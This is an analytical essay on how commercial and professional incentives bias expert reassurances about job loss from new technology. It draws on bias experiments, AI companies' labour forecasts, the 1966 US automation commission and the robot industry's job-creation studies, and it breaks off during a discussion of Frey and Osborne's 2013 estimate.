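# How incentives shape expert reassurance about disruptive technology

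## What it means for an incentive to bias a reassurance

When a new technology threatens jobs, savings or safety, governments and the public ask experts how bad the damage will be. Many of the experts who answer work for or advise the firms that sell the technology, or would like to. Psychologists, economists and philosophers of science have studied how such ties affect expert judgment, often in fields where they have long caused problems, such as auditing, medicine and the courts.

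In April 2026, economists at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a study of how AI might affect American workers. They put just 18 percent of US jobs at a "relatively higher risk" of elimination in the near term, and Morningstar's *Even OpenAI's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* treated the study as an answer to gloomier forecasts. The estimate may well be sound, but OpenAI also has an interest in people believing it, since a public that expects mass unemployment from AI is likely to ask for laws against it. Whether that interest affected the estimate is a separate question, and answering it requires some definitions.

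A reassurance is a public statement, by someone who appears as an expert, that a technology's harms will be small, temporary or manageable. An interested speaker is someone who gains money, work, access or standing if people believe a particular claim. An independent speaker has no such stake in that claim, but may have one in others. Access counts because scholars court companies for private datasets that can make a career, as Kate Conlow notes in an article on economists' conflicts of interest. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition for economics research, which counts ideological stakes along with financial and professional ones. This section leaves out ideological stakes because a speaker's convictions can make a statement wrong, but they are part of what the speaker would have said without the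 incentive.

Readers often cannot tell which kind of speaker is addressing them. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), one article on AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed industry ties, including Meta's vice president of AI research.

Incentive bias is the difference between what a speaker says and what the same speaker would have said without the stake. People can easily allege this bias but struggle to demonstrate it, because the speaker never made the second statement.

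### How an incentive reaches a public statement

Shading means that a speaker slants a claim, knowingly or not. The crudest kind is deliberate. *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) describes an experiment in which advisers who knew the odds on three investments made recommendations to clients who did not. More than half of the advisers recommended the riskiest option when offered a small bonus for doing so, and almost none did without the bonus.

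Researchers can tilt a result without writing a false sentence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of statistical thresholds in studies of Facebook. A study's p-value is the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect. Meta's internal researchers accepted benefits to well-being at a lenient threshold, a p-value below 0.1. In a collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 election, withdrawal from the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump, at a p-value of 0.015. A correction for the number of comparisons raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the result as not significant, though it would have met the threshold used for benefits. The contrast suggests how much room a respectable design leaves for tilting a result, but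 it does not prove a double standard, because the strict correction is defensible on its own and the two studies were different projects.

In motivated reasoning, the speaker comes to believe the convenient claim. Ziva Kunda argued in *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) that people who want a particular conclusion search their memories and weigh evidence in the ways most likely to produce it, but reach it only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. That limit would stop an engineer from believing that a collapsed bridge is standing, but it does little to restrain technology forecasts, because an economist can find respectable grounds for a wide range of figures for employment in ten years.

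Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can step out of a partisan role when they are paid to. They put 112 participants into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave all of them the same information about a company. After advising their side, the agents wrote down a valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were told to be as impartial as they could and earned extra money for coming close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

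Agents on a flat fee also favored their own side, though they gained nothing from its success, and Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the agents on commission. The study had fewer than sixty agents across three pay schemes, so it could have missed a moderate effect of money. But loyalty to a client seems to be enough to bias judgment, so experts on a fixed salary could be biased even when they truthfully say that their pay doesn't depend on their conclusions.

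Being assigned a side can bias practiced arguers, not only people recruited through newspaper advertisements. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports on four international debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random and the speakers have often spent years arguing for whatever they draw. After fifteen minutes of preparation, before anyone had spoken, debaters were more inclined to believe factual statements that helped their side and more confident that the same side would win in other rooms. A tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy did not remove the effect, though the effect was only about a fifth of the size usual in laboratory studies.

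An incentive can bias reassurance by selecting which experts the public hears, even if no expert changes their mind. Suppose ten economists honestly expect a technology to eliminate 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 percent of jobs. Their average is 5.5 percent. If the industry hires the three most hopeful and puts them on television, the public hears an average of 2 percent from sincere people. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use historical cases from medicine and a formal model to argue that where scientists differ in their methods and a merit system rewards success, industry funding can bias a whole community without corrupting any member of it. The right comparison for this kind of bias is between the experts the public hears and those it would have heard without the incentive.

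Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company selects experts for their optimism. Between May and July 2026, Google and Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, hired three prominent economists who study AI and work. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku 2026) reports that all three had earlier published research on the potential economic benefits of highly advanced AI. Companies selecting for optimism might make these hires, but so might companies hiring the best people in a small field.

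A company can also publish accurate results while withholding unwelcome ones. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund with backing from Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers in the tech industry would not let them publish. He named no firms, so nobody can check his account. Four Meta employees offered firmer evidence when they gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report Meta's reply that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

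Finally, people tend to drop qualifications when they repeat a claim. OpenAI's economists wrote about near-term risk, but the headline on Morningstar's story called the AI job apocalypse "overstated", with no time limit. A reader who saw only the headline would be more reassured than the study justifies. Nobody at OpenAI had to exaggerate for this to happen. The incentive matters afterwards, because a speaker who gains from the shorter version has little reason to correct it.

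### Error, accuracy and argument

A reassurance that fails badly invites the thought that somebody paid for it. Write *s* for the forecast that a speaker states, *h* for the forecast that the same speaker would have stated without the stake, and *x* for what happens. Then

*s* − *x* = (*s* − *h*) + (*h* − *x*)

A forecast's error, *s* − *x*, is the sum of the incentive bias, *s* − *h*, and the ordinary error, *h* − *x*. Here *s* is the stated forecast, *h* is the forecast the speaker would have made without the incentive, and *x* is the outcome. Suppose a consultant says that a machine will eliminate 2 percent of an industry's jobs and it eliminates 10 percent. If the consultant would also have said 2 percent without being paid, the incentive bias is zero and the whole error is ordinary. Now suppose the machine does eliminate 2 percent, but the consultant expected 6 percent and lowered the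 number to please a client. The forecast is correct only because an incentive bias of −4 points cancelled an ordinary error of +4 points.

Luck also makes probability forecasts harder to judge, since an expert who gives each of ten disasters a 10 percent chance should expect about one of them to happen. And *x* is itself an estimate. If employment in an industry falls by a tenth, the part caused by the machine depends on what would have happened without it. Speakers with a stake in the answer can bias that estimate as easily as the forecast.

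Having a stake in a conclusion does not refute the argument for it either. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left the company in May 2026, told Tiku that data on how people use chatbots cannot show whether a worker is about to lose a job to an AI agent. Showing that requires watching an employer redesign the work. Her objection would apply equally to a study by a trade union. Motive becomes relevant where readers have to take something on trust, such as data outsiders cannot see or the researchers' assurance that they left nothing out. How far trust should fall depends on the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely the expert is to make the statement if the claim is true than if it is false.

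Some conflicts of interest produce no detectable bias. In *Does Conflict of Interest Lead to Biased Coverage?*, DellaVigna and Hermle (2014) examined film reviews in outlets owned by News Corp. and Time Warner, which also owned film studios. They matched reviewers by taste, so as not to mistake shared preferences for favoritism, and found no evidence that the outlets went easier on their sister studios' films. One plausible reason is that readers can check a review by seeing the film that weekend, which they can't do with a twenty-year employment forecast.

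### Four tests

Since nobody can observe what a speaker would have said without the stake, any test has to put something observable in its place.

An obvious substitute is an independent speaker with the same information. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two standard risk instruments, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. According to an account in Big Think, the scores differed with the side. Because the researchers assigned the sides, the gap cannot be due to each side choosing experts who already favored it, as it might be in a real trial. *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists the possibilities: the expert may be a hired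 gun, may unconsciously want to be a good member of the team, or may be an outlier whose existing views happened to suit the client. An observer cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing the two sides' experts.

Interested speakers may also know more. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, a study of medical journals, raises the possibility that drug companies seek out better researchers. Technology companies hold data that outsiders cannot get. For either reason, an insider's more optimistic forecast may be the more accurate one. But outsiders may be less independent than they look. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of "a future in which they work for Anthropic". If such hopes soften what academics say, the gap between insiders' and outsiders' views understates the bias.

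Comparing what one speaker says before and after their stake changes removes the differences between people. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language technology, proposes doing this systematically by comparing researchers' output before and after they join industry. But people do not change jobs at random. Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, reported that Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI, warned that AI labs were taking a "very risky gamble" with humanity. His job may have kept him quiet until then, or growing alarm may have led him to leave, and the order of events would be the same either way.

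Evidence changes over time too, so a revised message may mean only that the speaker has learned something. *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) found that audiences read consistent advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of limited knowledge, and distrust experts either way. A speaker whose message stays the same after their stake has ended may still be biased by it. Chen and Gesche had their advisers counsel a second client with no bonus on offer. Among those who had earlier had the chance of a bonus, 30 percent still recommended the riskiest option, against almost none of the others. Similarly, a former industry economist could keep giving the industry's view after the industry stops paying them.

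Comparing public with private statements is the best way to catch deliberate shading and withholding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Exxon's researchers made remarkably accurate predictions of global temperature rise in the late 1970s, and that the company chose not to disclose them. In a National Academies publication, the epidemiologist David Michaels describes how fossil fuel companies whose internal papers were accurate also funded groups that said too little was known to act. Such a mismatch between private and public statements rules out an honest mistake by the company as a whole, though its spokesperson may never have read the scientists' memos. Private documents also become public mostly because someone wanted to expose something, so companies whose private and public views agree rarely make the news.

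Anonymous surveys give a weaker version of the same comparison. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected anonymous judgments from 272 experts and reported them only in aggregate, which they say limits the influence of individual interests. Anonymity removes the audience but cannot remove motivated reasoning, as the private valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiment show. Agreement between experts' public and private statements is therefore little more than evidence of sincerity.

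The remaining test compares a speaker's words with the speaker's own conduct. If an executive tells the public that a product will cost few jobs but draws up the company's budget on the opposite assumption, the budget contains the better forecast. But conduct can differ from words for other reasons. People sell shares in companies they admire because they need to buy a house, for example. Matching conduct is also weak evidence, because people can come to believe advice they first shaded for money. Chen and Gesche also asked their advisers to pick one of the three investments for themselves, with no bonus attached. Slightly under 10 percent of the control group took the riskiest one, and advisers who had earlier been offered the bonus were almost three times as likely to do so. Chen and Gesche's explanation is that choosing differently would have meant admitting that the bonus had swayed them.

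### When alarm pays

These tests apply equally to people who warn of disaster, because alarm can also be profitable. Consultants sell preparation for the crises they announce. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, complained in HR Magazine that consultants' reports work like drug advertisements that begin by describing a disease you did not know you had. Researchers and campaigners can raise money by pointing to the size of a danger, journalists attract readers by reporting it, and a large company may welcome safety rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

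AI companies have reasons both to warn about AI and to reassure people about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Fortune (2026) observed that such statements may help to justify the companies' valuations. But the same article links them to a public backlash and cites a poll in which 26 percent of US voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent negatively. *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among those who signed a July 2026 statement in which hundreds of economists warned that institutions "must act now" on AI and jobs. Morningstar's headline began with "Even OpenAI's top economist", implying that an AI company's economist would normally predict catastrophe. That "even" makes sense if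 OpenAI benefits from looking powerful to investors, but much less if it benefits from looking harmless to legislators. It probably benefits from both, so anyone who suspects bias first has to work out which way the incentive pushes for the claim and audience in question.

The most credible warnings ought to be statements against interest, claims that would hurt the speaker if people believed them. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, looks like an example. Jason Furman, who once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of thirty-five did. He reported that the reaction was generally negative, including from friends and former colleagues. Many of those critics have a stake in the value of economists' work, though that does not make their objections wrong. Furman lost goodwill by making the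 claim, but his title exempts his own last job, so the claim threatens younger economists much more than him.

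## Business associations on automation and jobs, 1954 to 2026

The tests in the previous section are easiest to try on an old dispute, because enough time has passed to check both sides' forecasts. After the Second World War, American car makers linked their machine tools so that parts moved between them without anyone handling them, and airlines began keeping seat records on electronic machines. People called the new methods automation, and many workers feared for their jobs.

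The National Association of Manufacturers, which represented industrial employers, published the pamphlet *Calling All Jobs* in 1955, with a foreword dated November 1954. The association's members bought automated machinery, had to bargain with unions over it, and had to worry about legislation. The pamphlet mentions a senator who wanted to tax machines and a New York building contractor who wanted to limit them to a forty-hour week.

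The association conceded that "Machines do destroy jobs" but argued that they create more than they destroy. Between 1850 and 1953 the American population grew about sevenfold and the number of workers ninefold, while machines came to do nearly all the physical work. In the 1920s, 887,000 people found work as chauffeurs and truck drivers, while the number driving teams of horses fell by 309,000. The association also quoted Philip Murray, the late president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a large union federation, who said in 1951 that he knew of no great technical advance that had thrown people out of work. This was close to a statement against a union leader's own interest, though the association chose which union leader to quote.

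The pamphlet has much less detail on the people who lost their jobs. The association wrote, without giving evidence, that makers of buggy whips "groused until they found new and better jobs." The pamphlet's example of chauffeurs is a happy one, but coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs between 1947 and 1954, the year of the foreword. Other defenders of machines used the same stories. *More Machines Mean More Jobs* (1955), published by FEE, a free-market foundation, opens with an inventor in Danzig whom the poor drowned in a creek for building a loom that wove six webs at once. The manufacturers had told the same story a few months earlier, so the two accounts are not independent evidence.

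Unions had their own reasons to emphasize the danger, which strengthened their case for severance pay, retraining and shorter hours. The auto workers' union took a report, UAW-CIO's *Automation* (1955), to its bargaining conference in Detroit in the same month as the manufacturers' foreword. Both sides then testified to a congressional subcommittee, whose findings are in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). Over nine days, the members heard from executives of Ford, General Electric and the manufacturers' association, and from union presidents including Walter Reuther of the CIO. No witness opposed automation. The members accepted much of the businesses' argument and expected many of the new jobs to be in service work, such as repairing televisions and cars. But they warned against relying on new industries to absorb displaced workers,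 because those industries would be highly automated from the start. They also expected hardship for middle-aged workers whose skills suddenly became obsolete.

The manufacturers were right about total employment, which rose from about 60 million Americans in 1954 to about 86 million in 1975, the year the foreword looked ahead to. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020), in a report for MIT on the future of work, show that the share of adults in paid work rose for most of the past 125 years.

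The association's pamphlet noted that dial telephones were spreading, "Yet we have more telephone operators than ever before." A total like this can hide losses to individual workers. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records to study the period from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T replaced operators with dial switching in one city after another. Young women who entered the labor market after the change were about as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service employers hired more of them. But women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

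### The commission of 1966

Unemployment was near 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, then rose gradually. It fell in good years but was higher in each boom than in the one before, and many people blamed machines. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, few of whom had money at stake, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum. It argued that computers and automatic machinery were breaking the link between work and income, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right. According to a contemporary essay in The New York Review of Books, the group believed that automation was a radical break with earlier mechanization and that the pace of change was accelerating. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts that Robert Heilbroner, an economist who signed the memorandum,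 warned that human labor was being "gradually rendered redundant".

The administration replied that the president had already asked Congress for a commission on the subject. That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), is unusually useful for studying what people say when they have a stake in the subject, because so many such people signed the report. Of the fourteen members, three were union leaders, including Reuther, and four ran large companies: IBM, Texas Instruments, Polaroid and American Electric Power. The others included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Whitney Young of the National Urban League, a civil rights organization. Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM joined the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers,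 because IBM made and sold them.

Watson had replaced John Snyder, who died in April 1965 and whose company, U.S. Industries, made automatic equipment. Snyder had told Congress in 1963 that automation was eliminating more than 40,000 jobs a week. His claim was a poor guide to total employment, although the usual rule would give it extra weight because it risked turning the public against the machines he sold.

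The commission concluded that the machines had not caused the high unemployment of the late 1950s. Its argument was partly arithmetic. When each hour of work produces more, and more people want jobs, output has to grow just to keep unemployment where it is:

required growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labor force − decline in hours per worker

Output grew by 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and the commission calculated that another 0.4 points of annual growth would have stopped unemployment from rising. Growth then picked up to about 4.6 percent a year, helped by a large tax cut in 1964. Unemployment fell from 5.6 percent at the end of 1960 to 4.1 percent at the end of 1965, and was 3.8 percent when the report appeared (Conversable Economist, *Automation and Job Loss*, 2014). If machines had been the main cause of unemployment, extra spending should have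 done little to reduce it.

Some critics thought growth would not reach the people who needed it. *Automation and the State*, an essay in Commentary, objected that growth of up to 6 percent had brought no new jobs to "the displaced, the young, the unskilled". The commission answered that young, unskilled and Black workers had gained more than their share of the new jobs during 1965. That was a strong reply, but spending on the Vietnam War was also rising, and the commission acknowledged that this made the outlook harder to judge.

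The commission's reassurance depended on output growing by more than 4 percent a year over the next five years, because it expected output per hour to grow by 2.8 percent a year and the labor force by 1.9 percent, with hours falling slowly. It admitted that the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long. It also refused to look more than ten years ahead.

The commission summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work," a line economists still quote. In the next sentence, it made economic policy responsible for keeping demand growing in step with productivity. It also described how the change had already affected farm owners and workers, whose number fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left, the commission wrote, "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto."

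The commission recommended that the government become the employer of last resort, starting with about 500,000 public service jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion, and that every family be guaranteed a minimum income. It also recommended fourteen years of free public education, a national computer system to match people to jobs, and a permanent program to help families who had to move away from declining areas. Congress never enacted a job guarantee or a general minimum income.

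In their comments on the report, Reuther and the other two union leaders, joined by Young and the consultant Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, regretted that it lacked a "tone of urgency". Philip Sporn of American Electric Power, joined by Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments, complained that it gave too little emphasis to the good that technology does. Each side's objections matched its interests, as one would predict, but they concerned the report's tone, and both sides accepted its analysis. The union leaders even wrote that the problems of the next decade would "not be unsolvable economically", which weakened their case for alarm. A finding that people with opposed stakes all sign is much better evidence than the same finding in one side's pamphlet, although a compromise text can hide considerable private doubt.

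Its projections came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected 75.9 million nonfarm jobs in 1975, close to the actual number of about 77 million. But the bureau had assumed 3 percent unemployment, and the rate averaged 8.5 percent in 1975, a recession year.

The sentence about jobs and work is easy to repeat without the commission's recommendations. The economist who writes the blog Conversable Economist sometimes brings up the episode to people who fear that technology is about to decimate American jobs. Told briefly, the episode sounds like a false alarm, and a listener would not guess that the commission thought displaced workers needed a guaranteed income. *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), by the MIT labor economist David Autor, does quote the sentence along with several of the recommendations.

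The business lobby was right about the number of jobs, and independent economists using the same statistics agreed, so there is little reason to attribute that claim to incentive bias. The Triple Revolution group was wrong about the number of jobs, although it had much less to gain. The lobby's claim about the buggy-whip makers was weaker. The unions were right that some workers would be harmed by progress that benefited everyone else, although they stood to gain from saying so.

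### Counting the jobs that robots create

In 2009 the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade association, commissioned the London consultancy Metra Martech to study how robots affect employment. The federation had a stake in the result. The resulting study, *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment* (Gorle and Clive, 2011), attributed two to three million manufacturing jobs to just over a million robots, or two to three jobs per robot. Including downstream jobs, mostly in selling the products, brought the total to between 8 and 10 million.

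| Where the jobs come from | Jobs credited to robots, 2008 |
|---|---|
| Making, installing and running robots | 300,000 |
| Products that need a robot's precision or consistency | 2 to 3 million |
| Work in conditions unsatisfactory for people | 150,000 to 300,000 |
| Industries that would otherwise lose out to cheaper countries | 2 to 3 million, at least half of them already counted above |
| Selling and distributing new products | 3 to 5 million |
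| Published total | 8 to 10 million |

Without the overlap that Gorle and Clive acknowledge, the parts add up to between about 6.5 and 10 million, which does not quite match the total.

Gorle and Clive estimated most of the figures by multiplying the number of people who work in an industry by the share of jobs they thought would not exist without robots. For cars, the share was 10 to 15 percent of 10 to 12 million workers worldwide, which gave 1 to 1.5 million jobs. They called the column of shares "controversial" and wrote that no agreed statistics existed. To check their assumptions, they sent questions to experts who were members of the federation, and eighteen replied. The federation was their client and also supplied the robot counts.

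For American electronics, Gorle and Clive looked at the kinds of work in the industry and estimated that 10 to 15 percent of it was connected to robotics, or potentially could be. Their next table gives the same 10 to 15 percent as the share of jobs that would not exist without robots. They therefore counted jobs that robots might one day take over as jobs that robots had created.

To measure a technology's effect, you have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Gorle and Clive counted the jobs that would disappear in a world without robots, but left out the jobs that would replace them. They wrote that without robots some production would move to low-cost countries, where people would assemble the products by hand, yet they did not subtract those jobs from their total. Their definition is even looser for the car industry, where a job counts as dependent on robots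 if it would not exist "at that location". If a German car plant would otherwise have moved to Poland, its jobs are included in the world total of jobs created, although the world would have had them anyway.

Some of the federation's experts wanted to count more jobs, including much of car sales and distribution. Gorle and Clive refused because that business existed before robots were common. Another expert objected to counting jobs in mobile phone shops, arguing that "most viable products would be produced in some manner with or without robots." Gorle and Clive printed the objection but still counted those jobs, which make up the main part of the 3 to 5 million in sales and distribution.

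The federation commissioned an update after the financial crisis. In *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment*, Gorle and Clive (2013) mostly applied the old estimates of robots' share of job growth to each industry's growth from 2008 to 2011. The car industry had added 700,000 workers worldwide, so they credited robots with 70,000 to 100,000 of those jobs. The method would have given robots the same credit even if cars had sold better because Chinese families had more money.

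The update came out in February 2013, after the CBS program 60 Minutes asked whether robots were hurting job growth. Gorle and Clive wrote that they did not claim their numbers were exact. Gudrun Litzenberger, the federation's general secretary, announced, "Our study proves that robots create jobs", according to *IFR says robots will create more than two million jobs* (2013).

The job estimates also grew as others repeated them. Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Robots to create more than a million jobs by 2016* (2011) changed two to three million jobs to "close to three million". The update credited robots with 50,000 to 80,000 new jobs in electrical and electronics manufacturing between 2008 and 2011. Vision Systems Design's *Industrial robots help create 80,000 jobs in electronics industry* (2014) used the top of that range in its headline. The trade press also circulated a ratio of 3.6 jobs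 per robot, higher than the two to three in the 2011 summary.

The most useful criticism of the study came from Frank Tobe, who published a newsletter about the robot business. His Robohub article *Do industrial robots really have a positive impact on employment?* (2013) began by answering "Of course they do". He then explained that the consultants had been unable to measure the jobs that robots displaced, and that nobody could calculate a true figure for downstream jobs without knowing how many jobs one robot replaces. He still called the study a valuable tool. His criticism was valid, and he had little to gain from making it because he depended on the industry.

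The incentive probably mainly affected the choice of question. Anyone who counts the jobs that depend on a product will get a positive number. A study of typewriters, for example, would have found many jobs that depended on them.

### Robots in American towns

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo, then at Boston University, studied what happened to parts of the United States that received more robots than others between 1990 and 2007. They used the federation's own robot counts and divided the country into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it already had. A zone full of car factories, for example, was far more exposed than one full of insurance offices.

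An American industry might buy robots because it is already struggling, which would make the robots appear to have caused its problems. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore measured each industry's robot adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States. They also checked that the most exposed zones had not been declining faster than others before 1990.

One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs in a zone by about 0.39 percentage points and wages by about 0.77 percent, compared with less exposed zones. After allowing for the benefit of cheaper goods to people elsewhere, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated a national loss of 0.2 percentage points in employment and 0.42 percent in wages. That is about 3.3 jobs lost per robot, or some 400,000 over the period. The losses were serious for the towns affected, but 400,000 is well under 1 percent of American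 jobs.

The local result is firmer than the national one. Comparing zones cannot detect a benefit that reaches every zone equally, so the national number depends on a model of trade between zones. Someone who thinks the model understates the gains from cheaper goods can accept the local losses and still doubt the national estimate.

In May 2020 the International Federation of Robotics replied that two facts contradicted the research. Employment in the American car industry, the largest user of robots, had risen by 22 percent between 2013 and 2018, from 824,400 to 1,005,000, while the number of robots at work worldwide had grown by about 65 percent. The federation also wrote that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had reported "a positive impact on the job market", but the bureau had counted the jobs without attributing them to robots.

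The choice of starting year makes a great difference. The table below keeps the federation's figure for 2018 and changes only the starting year. The 2008 figure is from Gorle and Clive, and those for 2000, 2007 and 2009 are rounded from the bureau's series.

| Starting year | US car industry jobs that year | Change by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | about 1,310,000 | about −23% |
| 2007 | about 990,000 | about +1% |
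| 2008 | 880,000 | +14% |
| 2009 | about 660,000 | about +50% |
| 2013 | 824,400 | +22% |

Most of the gain since 2013 was recovery from a deep recession, and none of it falls within the period Acemoglu and Restrepo studied. The federation may have chosen 2013 only because its robot figures covered five years, and another starting year would have been more flattering.

Even with data from better years, the argument would have failed, because an increase in car jobs cannot show whether there would have been more of them without robots. Suppose that jobs grow by 5 percent in a town with many robots and by 8 percent in a similar town with few. Employment has risen in both towns, but robots may have reduced growth in the first by 3 percentage points. The federation fairly pointed out that results from 1990 to 2007 may not hold for later robots, but supporting that point would have required repeating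 the comparison with later data.

### Evidence closer to the federation's view

Other independent researchers have found much less harm. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in seventeen countries between 1993 and 2007, again with the federation's data. They found that robots raised productivity and lowered prices without significantly reducing total employment, but reduced the share of work that went to low-skilled workers.

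A German study with a design similar to the American one, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen, Suedekum and Woessner, 2021), found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs in exposed areas but that new service jobs fully made up for the loss. Most of the burden fell on young people just starting work, because firms tended to keep existing employees and give them new tasks. The result makes it harder to argue that comparing local areas is bound to produce bad news about robots. It also suggests that a country's institutions matter a great deal, and therefore that neither the American nor the German figure applies everywhere.

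The International Federation of Robotics collected the evidence for its side in *The Impact of Robots*, a position paper from August 2026. The paper is more careful than the press releases of 2013. The federation now says that robots displace workers as well as create jobs, and that findings for the United States are "more mixed", with some studies finding job losses. The paper's reference list omits the best known of these studies, by Acemoglu and Restrepo. Its account of Graetz and Michaels leaves out their finding about low-skilled workers, although the federation says elsewhere in the paper that demand for such workers falls in automated sectors.

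Much of the federation's case rests on studies of individual factories. One German study found 24 percent more new hires in the year that a plant adopted robots. Such studies are often sound, but they cannot settle how robots affect total employment. If a factory with robots adds 100 workers by taking orders from rivals that then lay off 120, a study of that factory will show a gain of 100. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found this pattern in France. Firms that adopted robots grew, their competitors shrank by more, and the overall association between robots and employment was negative. The federation lists that paper among its references, and its own text warns once that robots could hurt employment at rival companies, under a heading about robots' positive impact on wages.

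Some of the other support comes from interested parties. The federation's claim that robots provided about a tenth of the growth in income per person between 1993 and 2016 traces back to a consultancy's report for Redwood, which sells automation software. The federation also cites the World Economic Forum's forecast of a net gain in jobs worldwide, then lists five weaknesses of automation forecasts, all of them reasons to think that such forecasts exaggerate job losses. If forecasts are that unreliable, the Forum's is suspect too.

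One of the paper's headings, "Robots substitute labor but not jobs", nearly reverses the commission's sentence of 1966. The federation's policy proposals also differ from the commission's. It asks governments for technical education, retraining, money for innovation and lighter regulation, but not for an income floor or public jobs for people whom retraining fails to help. Training and subsidies would help its members sell robots, while an income floor might lead to a tax on robots.

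The federation also acknowledges that artificial intelligence is changing how people work with robots, but it sees no reason to expect a much different effect on jobs. Milton Guerry, then its president, said much the same about automation in general in the 2020 reply. Although the 1966 commission could draw on Solow and a year of hearings, it would not commit itself beyond 1976.

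## Management consultancies as forecasters of job loss

The International Federation of Robotics paid for its job estimates, so readers could see who had wanted them. Consultancies such as McKinsey and PwC often study the future of work at their own expense and give the reports away. Some of the executives who read a report later pay the firm to help them prepare for the changes it predicts.

Gartner sells research and advice to managers who buy technology. In a free press release, *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017), it forecast that AI would eliminate 1.8 million jobs in 2020 and create 2.3 million. In the same release, Gartner analyst Svetlana Sicular said, "Now is the time to really impact your long-term AI direction." The release ends by directing clients to a fuller report on AI and work, and to a collection on using AI to transform a business.

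Executives should buy advice if it is worth more than it costs. Suppose they think a technology will disrupt their business with probability *p*, that they would lose *L* if they did nothing, and that good advice would prevent a share *e* of the loss. Then

value of the advice = *p* × *L* × *e*

If a firm has a 50 percent chance of losing $20 million to disruption, and advice would prevent 30 percent of that loss, the advice is worth $3 million. A forecast that little will change lowers the chance or size of the loss, and a forecast of unavoidable ruin lowers the share that advice could prevent, so neither gives firms much reason to buy advice. Consultancies sell the most advice by forecasting that disruption will be large and that firms which invest now will come out ahead.

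The formula does not include total employment. An employer can profit from automation whether or not the displaced workers find other jobs, so a consultancy has no strong commercial reason to predict either a net loss or a net gain in jobs. Predicting a net gain may help a little, since executives probably like to hear that their new machines will not put people out of work. Bad forecasts could damage a firm's reputation, but few clients go back to check a ten-year-old forecast.

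### Counting occupations or counting tasks

The best-known estimate of the period came from two Oxford academics. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerization. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labeled 70 occupations they felt confident about, marking each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then described each occupation by its scores in a government database on nine qualities they thought machines would struggle to match, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. An algorithm learned how the scores related to the labels and estimated the probability of computerization for each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed every job in an occupation with a probability of 70 percent or more as high risk.

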